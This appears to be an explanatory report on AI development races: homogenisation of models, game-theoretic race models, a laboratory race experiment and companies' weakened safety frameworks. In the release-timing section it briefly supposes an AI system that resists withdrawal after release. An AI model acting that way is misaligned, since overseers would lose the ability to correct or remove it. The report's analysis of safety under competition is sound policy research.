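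Other tasks allow a comparison with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how people in different cultures express emotions had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another, but only 0.47 with human ratings.

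### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tracked 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects. The average distance between answers from different providers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

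Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found a more mixed trend in 15 open-weight models from five developers. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance in overall meaning between models' answers fell by 10%. But when they matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%, and this finer measure agreed better with human judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly, 14 showed models becoming less alike, for instance in vocabulary and in how they began and ended their answers.

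Most of Qiu's models were small, while Patel's sample included 33 closed models, so Patel's results are better evidence about the frontier. Still, Patel and colleagues relied on the overall measure of meaning, which can miss differences in detail. Together, the two studies suggest that models increasingly give the same broad answer but differ in the details. The broad answer probably matters more for a search that depends on new ideas.

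A developer's models also remain recognisably similar to one another. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 models and finds that answers from different developers' models became more similar with newer releases. Even so, 21 of the 32 were closest to another model from their own family.

### Variety in research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of AI research by sorting papers from a large online archive into several hundred topics, then calculating how evenly the papers were spread and how different the topics were. By most of their measures, variety rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017, with some signs of decline. The data end in August 2020, before today's language models, so they are better evidence of how a research boom can stop adding variety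 than of the field's present state.

Company research covered a narrower range of topics than other research, even in samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on computer vision, language and the computing infrastructure for deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks, which underlies today's models). They did relatively little research on other AI methods or on the social and ethical effects of AI.

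Individual organisations generally broadened their research over time, even while the variety of research across the field stagnated. Klinger and colleagues point out that this can happen if the organisations all expand into the same topics.

### Why developers converge

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) surveys earlier research and names post-training, the further training that makes a model a useful assistant, as the most consistently identified cause of repetitive output. Qiu and colleagues followed two open-weight models through post-training. The models' own answers were 0.252 apart in overall meaning after training on example answers, and 0.172 apart, about a third less, after further training on which answers people prefer. The models still began, ended and laid out their answers differently. Two models are a small sample, but Qiu and colleagues observed the change as it happened, whereas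 most other explanations are conjectures.

Developers also share much before post-training begins. Nearly all use the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and train it to predict the next word. Changing the design may not be enough to produce variety, and Goel and colleagues found signs of this with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data and text written by other companies' models may contribute to the similarity between models, but they tested neither idea. Patel and colleagues could not rule out that some providers had trained on rivals' outputs. Staff who change companies, as Anthropic's founders did, presumably take methods with them.

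Hardware can favour one method over another for reasons unrelated to its merits. Klinger and colleagues write that many of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical at scale only in the 2010s. One reason was the graphics chip, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Deep learning's success then attracted money for more data and more suitable chips, the kind of self-reinforcing lead that Arthur's model describes.

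Competition can add to the convergence. Companies that compete on the same benchmarks have reason to copy whatever raises the scores. Klinger and colleagues also cite economic models in which firms race towards the research with the quickest returns and neglect research with larger long-term benefits. In another, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would gain from continued work on an alternative. A new company that raises money by promising to catch up with the leaders will probably face the same pressures.

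### Differences in safety methods

None of this shows that developers pursue safety in the same way. The studies compared models' answers, not developers' research programmes or the values they publish for their models. Two companies could test for deception quite differently and still sell models that make the same mistakes in an exam. Developers do differ in some policies that matter for safety. For example, Moonshot publishes its models' weights, while Anthropic keeps its own private.

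But methods that look different may fail together. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its inventors proposed it as an addition to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Later research found that the two had much the same effect on a model's behaviour. If one company relied on unlearning and a rival relied on refusal training, their safeguards might therefore differ less than their descriptions suggest.

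### Keeping different approaches alive

If company research is narrower than public research, one remedy is to give more computing power to researchers outside companies, as Konwinski's proposed research commons would. The results from Klinger and colleagues offer some support for this, but the benefit may depend on who gets the computing power. The organisations with the narrowest research in their data included Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for individual organisations were very uncertain. A public programme that favoured the most prestigious applicants might fund more of what companies already do.

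Another remedy is to fund methods that are out of fashion. Deep learning, once out of fashion itself, is the obvious precedent. But it is an example chosen with hindsight, so it doesn't show how many other neglected methods would have succeeded with the same sustained support. As in Arthur's model, support costs least early on, but that is also when funders know least about the alternatives. Klinger and colleagues see a case for public action to preserve variety, but they warn of obstacles in information, incentives and scale. They present evidence of the problem but don't test a remedy.

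Users can get somewhat more variety from existing models by rewording their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety across their 15 models. But the number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Rewording a request is therefore a poor substitute for having developers who work differently.

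Funders could at least check whether the projects they pay for really differ. Goel and colleagues suggest measuring how similar models are after researchers apply different safety methods to them. If two methods leave models with the same failures, adding a team to work on the second method provides little extra protection, even if that team belongs to a different company.

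## Why would more competitors make a race more dangerous?

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races to work out when rivalry makes developers careless and whether more rivals make the problem worse. These models show what would follow if each developer pursued its own interests under stated conditions. Those conditions include an assumed level of danger, so the models can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is. In most of them, more competitors mean more risk, but the size of the effect, and occasionally its direction, depends on the conditions assumed.

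### A leader can only be as careful as its lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), to which several later papers respond, models n developers competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability c (its skill and resources) and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so every precaution slows progress. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't matter, because only the winner's AI comes into use.

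A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures how much the developer minds losing. The developer doesn't care who builds the AI when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that all the developers know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − d, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, which is the chance s that the leader's AI is safe times the value 1 − e of a rival's safe win. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses s = d/e,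 or 1 if d/e is larger than 1.

For example, if e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win only with a safety level below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the runner-up stays behind. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader would take every precaution.

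Adding developers makes a race more dangerous, even when the new ones are no more reckless than the others, because it becomes more likely that someone is close behind the leader. Suppose each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The n capabilities divide that range into n + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(n+1), and the leader's advantage over the runner-up is one of those gaps. When e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so expected safety is also 1/(n+1). Going from two developers to five therefore lowers expected safety from one third to one sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

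Lower hostility can offset the added danger of more rivals. With e = 0.5 and the same range of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42% with two developers and 67% with five. The risk with five is about the same as with two fully hostile developers (e = 1).

When capabilities are public, only the gap in capability between the top two developers affects the outcome. A newcomer far behind the leaders has no effect, but one that catches up with them may greatly increase the risk. In this model, the gaps of a few months between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore more worrying than the many companies behind them.

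### What developers know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also compared public information with two cases in which developers know less. In the first, each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In the second, developers don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought the second case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

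They also varied the maximum capability, µ, keeping the minimum at 0. Cutting all precautions adds at most 1 to a score, so the race depends mostly on skill when µ is large and mostly on risk-taking when µ is small. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to three settings.

| Setting | Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
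| e = 1, µ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Complete ignorance about who is ahead is never worse than the alternatives. A developer who doesn't know its position can't react to a close race, and it would bear the consequences of its own carelessness if it won.

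The main exception to the rule that more developers mean more risk is in the middle setting. When skill matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own capability, going from two developers to five slightly lowers the risk, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak developers cut corners in this case, and a weak developer is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The bottom setting has an exception about information. When skill matters little and the rivals are not very hostile, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each to know only its own capability.

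The warning about information also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the difference. In an early draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) replaced that rule with one in which a higher score only improves a developer's chances. They found that openness about capabilities then leads rivals to cut fewer corners if they learn they are far apart, and more if they learn they are close. The second effect can dominate when tiny leads decide the race, as Armstrong and colleagues had found, but when luck plays a larger part, public information is often safer than private information.

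Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. This is partly because losers tend to be the weaker developers, who take more risks, and partly because each developer relies on the other's precautions. Dropping the assumption seems realistic for AI, since a company in second place also trains and releases powerful models.

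### Racing when success is expected to do harm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

They found that splitting a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers, among more companies leads the industry as a whole to put more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is because a company with many rivals gives up a good part of its chance of winning whenever it moves resources into safety, which a company without rivals doesn't have to do.

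They also found that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, even the winner can expect to lose rather than gain from reaching AGI, yet the companies keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a company that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that this could be why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race. Rules that bound everyone would relieve each company of the pressure to keep up.

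Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the number of companies passes the critical number. When there are few companies, more resources can make each of them safer, because each has enough for safety work as well as capability work. Limits on computing power might therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda favours combining measures that keep the number of competitors low with support for those that remain.

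Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in late 2025, gives a simple algebraic version of racing at a loss. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. Let V be its value if it is safe, p the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. The player who deploys second gets a share S of the value. Then:

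- deploying first is worth (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- coming second is worth SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines because both players bear it whoever deployed, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)p), which does not include D.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), AGI has a 60% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1, its value is 10 and each player loses 20 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is then worth 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, and coming second is worth −8. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, although both would be better off at 0 if neither did. With these figures, players race whenever AGI is worth more than 1.7, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 15. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe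 were 60 instead of 20, the upper limit would rise to 42 while the lower stayed at 1.7, so a worse catastrophe would widen the suicide region without discouraging anyone from racing.

This conclusion applies only to players who already expect a rival to deploy, because the cancellation depends on comparing deploying first with coming second. A player that believed its rival would wait would compare −3 for deploying with 0 for waiting, and the size of the catastrophe would then matter. Tan acknowledges this limit when discussing a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to start racing at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

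Tan also considered a player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The catastrophe terms then no longer cancel, and the difference gives the player another reason to go faster. If it believes its AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, deploying first is worth an extra 0.1 × D, or 2 in the example above. This incentive to race grows with the size of the catastrophe the player fears. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned in a similar way, but if every developer thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rivals', at least some of them are wrong.

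### Releasing products before testing them fully

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied the release of finished products. Two companies each have an AI system that may be unsafe. Each can release its system now, or test it for one period and then release it if it passes. A company that releases first keeps a larger share of the market, for example because it has learned from its users or because customers find switching tiresome. If a product proves unsafe after release, the company withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

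Suppose each product has a 50% chance of being unsafe. A safe product with the market to itself earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1.2. Companies that are in the market together split the earnings and the costs, but a company that released a safe product first keeps 75% of the market when a safe rival arrives. Testing finds every fault. Releasing immediately then loses 0.1 on average in the first period, and the two companies' combined profit is highest if they test. The table gives one company's average profit in Choi and colleagues' model with these numbers.

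| | Unrelated faults, rival releases now | Unrelated faults, rival tests | Identical faults, rival releases now | Identical faults, rival tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company releases now | 0.325 | 0.338 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| Company tests first | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

If the two products' faults are unrelated, each company does best by copying the other. Both may test, or both may release early because each fears that the other will. If the faults are identical, so that either both products are safe or neither is, each company does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. Both therefore do so and earn 0.200, although both would have earned 0.250 by testing.

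Identical faults make things worse because a head start is valuable only if both products turn out to be safe. If just one is safe, its maker gets the whole market anyway. When the faults are unrelated, both products are safe 25% of the time, which makes the head start worth 0.0625. Identical faults raise these figures to 50% and 0.125. The head start therefore outweighs the first-period loss of 0.1 only when the faults are identical.

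Homogenisation could therefore give developers a stronger motive to release their products before testing them, as well as leaving them with fewer alternatives. The overlap between AI models' wrong answers doesn't show how strong this motive is, because the race model depends on whether entire products are safe or unsafe together.

Choi and colleagues also found that competition can make companies release too slowly to maximise their joint profits. If testing is unreliable and faults are closely related, one company's release shows the other whether its own product is safe. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even though they would earn more in total if both released early. As the chance of a fault rises, the problem changes from both companies releasing early to too few doing so. At high enough risk, neither company releases early, and neither should. But the argument for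 releasing early to learn depends on companies being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so it would not apply to an AI system that resisted withdrawal.

### How much racing comes from the prize?

A developer may race because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores the danger it creates for everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them, and developers that reach the more advanced AI earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

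Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard, meaning the accumulated risk of catastrophe, before a developer would accept it. The threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth for coming a month later), κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets r at 0.25% and π at one half. With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

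The formula comes from comparing one developer's gains and losses. With three developers, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% of a developer's expected payoff, 0.25% because the money comes sooner and 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize improves. The extra danger falls on all three, but each counts only its own third of the total loss. A developer will therefore delay another month only if doing so cuts the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, the threshold is 0.25%, because nobody's odds of winning change and the rule takes everyone's losses into account.

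| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, each counting all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three, with a prize that doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
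| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger due to the prize depends on which of the two motives Gan removes first. Making the prize independent of speed first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If developers already counted all the danger they created, the risk would be 33%, and making the prize independent of speed would then account for only 39% of that improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The shares differ because the motives multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the harm triples the effect of every reason to hurry, including the prize.

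Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The row for three racing developers therefore isn't a prediction, but the other rows follow from the model once those values are set. When Gan lowered the starting risk from 75% to 25%, the prize's average share of the improvement fell to 44%.

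In Gan's model, devoting more computing power to safety helps less than one might expect, because developers respond by racing faster. If every developer raised the share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Full openness would do better. If all developers published their capability findings immediately, none of them could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases come late and omit much private research, so they would capture only part of this benefit. They would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

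### A model in which two rivals are the worst case

Polborn, one of the three economists behind the model with a fixed pool of resources, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown limit it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

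In Polborn's model, a race is most dangerous with two competitors. He describes a contest in which small differences in strength matter a great deal and the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. By his formula, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. A single developer would be safer than any of these.

The reason is that loosening restrictions a little is likely to win the contest against one equally matched rival, but much less likely to win it against nine, while a catastrophe would be about as bad for the developer in either case. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." The result holds as long as no developer values the prize more than avoiding catastrophe. It also assumes that the developers settle on the safest stable outcome. It is also stable for every developer to be as reckless as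 possible, because one that held back alone would lose the contest without making anybody safer.

### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

| Model | What an extra rival brings | Whose precautions matter | Effect of going beyond two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own capability | The winner's | Usually more risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing, since the pool is fixed | Every company's choice between speed and safety | More risk |
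| Gan | Its own computing power | Every developer's pace | More risk in the cases calculated |
| Polborn | Its own technology | The least careful developer's | Less risk |
| Choi and colleagues | Only two companies | Each company's own | Not modelled |
| Tan | Only two players | The first to deploy | Not modelled, though Tan expects the cancellation to persist |

In all the models, having a rival can be more dangerous than having none. Their results differ much more on the effect of a third, fourth or fifth rival, which is what governments need to know when they decide whether to allow a merger or help a new company. The effect of an extra rival depends on whether the danger comes from the winner, from every developer or from the least careful one. None of these assumptions describes real AI perfectly. A single careless company might cause a disaster, and a larger field is more likely to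 include one. Polborn's model leaves this out because its developers all end up equally careful.

The size of the danger depends most on the assumption that whoever is slightly ahead wins the whole prize. In Gan's model with three developers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% if being ahead counts for half as much. In Polborn's example with two developers, it falls from 42% to 7% if differences in strength count for a tenth as much. Sharing the prize has a similar effect in Tan's model. With the figures used above, if the loser received about 47% of the value, the two players would wait to deploy until doing so benefited them jointly.

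Today's market doesn't look like a race for a single prize. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have paying customers, and they stay in business when a competitor takes the top score. The models would be more relevant if AI began to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months became permanent, or if companies and governments believed that this would soon happen, because the belief alone is enough to make them race.

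The claim that splitting an industry shifts it towards speed depends on a fixed pool of resources. That assumption is fairly accurate over a short period, because chip factories take years to build and a new developer has to outbid existing ones for chips and staff. Over a longer period, new developers may attract money that would otherwise not have gone into AI. In Gan's model, each developer brings its own computing power and the race still gets riskier in the calculated cases, so the broader worry about the number of developers doesn't depend on a fixed pool. When Gan assumes that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises with every addition up to five.

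Most of these models leave out liability, which changes the results when it is included. Tan found that a deposit which the first player forfeits for deploying an unsafe AGI would restore caution if it were twice as large as either player's loss from catastrophe. No company or country could post that much against global ruin, as Tan admits, but smaller deposits could still discourage survivable accidents. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company without competitors releases at the right time if its liability is the harm to society divided by 1 + C, where C is what consumers gain for each unit of profit. For example, if consumers gain four times as much as the company, it should pay for a fifth of the harm. A monopolist that pays less releases too early, and two rivals may do so even when liability is set correctly, because each wants the head start.

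Leaving out reputation is a bigger problem for the case against competition. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every precaution lowers a developer's score. But the precautions behind Amodei's race to the top would raise it, because they attract staff or customers. The models apply to precautions without that benefit, such as a long delay for testing that customers can't see and wouldn't pay for. Finding out which kind is more common requires evidence about how companies behave, which the models can't provide. The models also have developers choose only once, which rules out restraint that lasts because each side can respond to the other's earlier choices.

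In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, Tan and Gan, an additional developer never brings a new approach to safety, which is the main benefit that supporters of plural development expect. In the worked example, going from two developers to five halves the winner's expected safety, from one third to one sixth. To offset this, the three newcomers would have to discover methods that doubled the winner's safety and share them with whoever won.

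## What does the evidence show about safety under competition?

The evidence on whether competition makes AI developers careless comes from a laboratory game, companies' own documents, the history of other industries and expert judgement. Most of it describes how people behave while they compete, which doesn't by itself show that competition causes that behaviour. The best evidence would be a comparison of similar developers with and without close rivals, but none exists because every frontier developer has rivals.

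### A race game played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants played rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know which round would be the last.

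The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied for first split it. Only these players risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These payoffs reward a player for being slightly less careful than the rival. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player has a 10% risk of a setback but otherwise wins the whole prize, and earns about 99 units on average. If both always choose Unsafe, each earns only about 7 on average.

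Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data, people were not more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group was added later, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

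The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were ahead. If a player who is level has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the estimate implies about 57% for a player one step behind and 43% for a player one step ahead. However, this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first-round choices. When players had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. Across all situations combined, a player's position made no clear difference.

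The rival's last move was a better predictor. If a player who had just chosen Safe otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise that chance to about 65%. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout the game, the figure was about 57% and the effect was borderline significant.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because nobody played without a rival. It also left out the main danger in the race models, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Participants had no customers, regulators or reputation to consider. The results do suggest that risk-taking can spread from one competitor to another, even among people who aren't especially inclined to take risks.

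### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety frameworks provide more direct evidence. These are mostly voluntary documents in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. In some of them, companies now state how far their precautions depend on their competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical" capability. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that it could lower its requirements in an area if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge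 that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unguarded model would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it, because someone who wanted help with a weapon could use the rival's model. The promise to remain more protective than the rival should keep the companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, but it still allows the least careful developer to determine how far the others may relax. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the company has done so.

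Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

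| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
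| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is what worries people most about competition. In that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The commitment to delay while ahead resembles the result from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can only be as careful as its lead allows.

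Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These statements are good evidence that competition influenced the decision. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was reacting to competition it expected rather than to a rival that had overtaken it during a pause.

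Other causes also contributed. In a post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Finally, it pointed out that some of the safeguards it had planned might be impossible for any company acting alone. A monopolist would face this problem too, since the research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the government.

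The timing also suggests that competition was not the only cause. Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, when it promised to pause. By 2026 its models were much closer to the thresholds, so the promise was more likely to restrict its work. A company in that position may find it easier to blame its rivals than to admit that its promise has become burdensome. On the other hand, Anthropic applied stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 without waiting for competitors, and reports that the cost was reasonable.

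### How the companies compare

The most recent comparison of many developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Some had made their new positions conditional on what competitors do.

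| Company | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Four of the eight companies with earlier grades did worse this time, and only Meta did better. Some of the decline may come from changes to the index. The institute added indicators for military use and major safety incidents, and a new expert joined the panel.

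The three companies at the frontier have the best grades, even though they are in the closest race with one another. Developers who have fallen behind may take more risks, but other explanations fit the grades equally well. The leaders have more money for safety staff, attract more scrutiny and publish more about their work. The index relies mainly on public information, so a company that does careful work in private may get a poor grade. Since all nine companies have competitors, the grades can't show how any of them would behave without competition.

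The institute is also an interested party. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share that concern. The institute also helped fund Han's research. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because the businesses that use those models choose their own safety controls. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the graders' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the frameworks.

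### Less time for testing, and missing documents

The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier. According to the *Financial Times*, some testers had only days to examine a model, while GPT-4's testers had months. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it could now release better models more often and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper reviews. Automation could make a shorter review as thorough as a longer one, so the number of days is an imperfect measure of care. But automation can't replace every kind of test, because some dangers emerge only when skilled people spend weeks trying to misuse a model.

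OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had been using one of its models widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. A model that can act on a company's own systems could cause damage before that testing is complete. None of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its current flagship model would help people do something dangerous, which the graders considered a serious omission.

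AI companies have sometimes published safety documents after releasing a product, or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later, citing the release's experimental status. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. By June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still had not published a safety framework. Haste is a plausible reason for a late report on a new product, but it is a much weaker explanation for a company going several years without publishing a framework.

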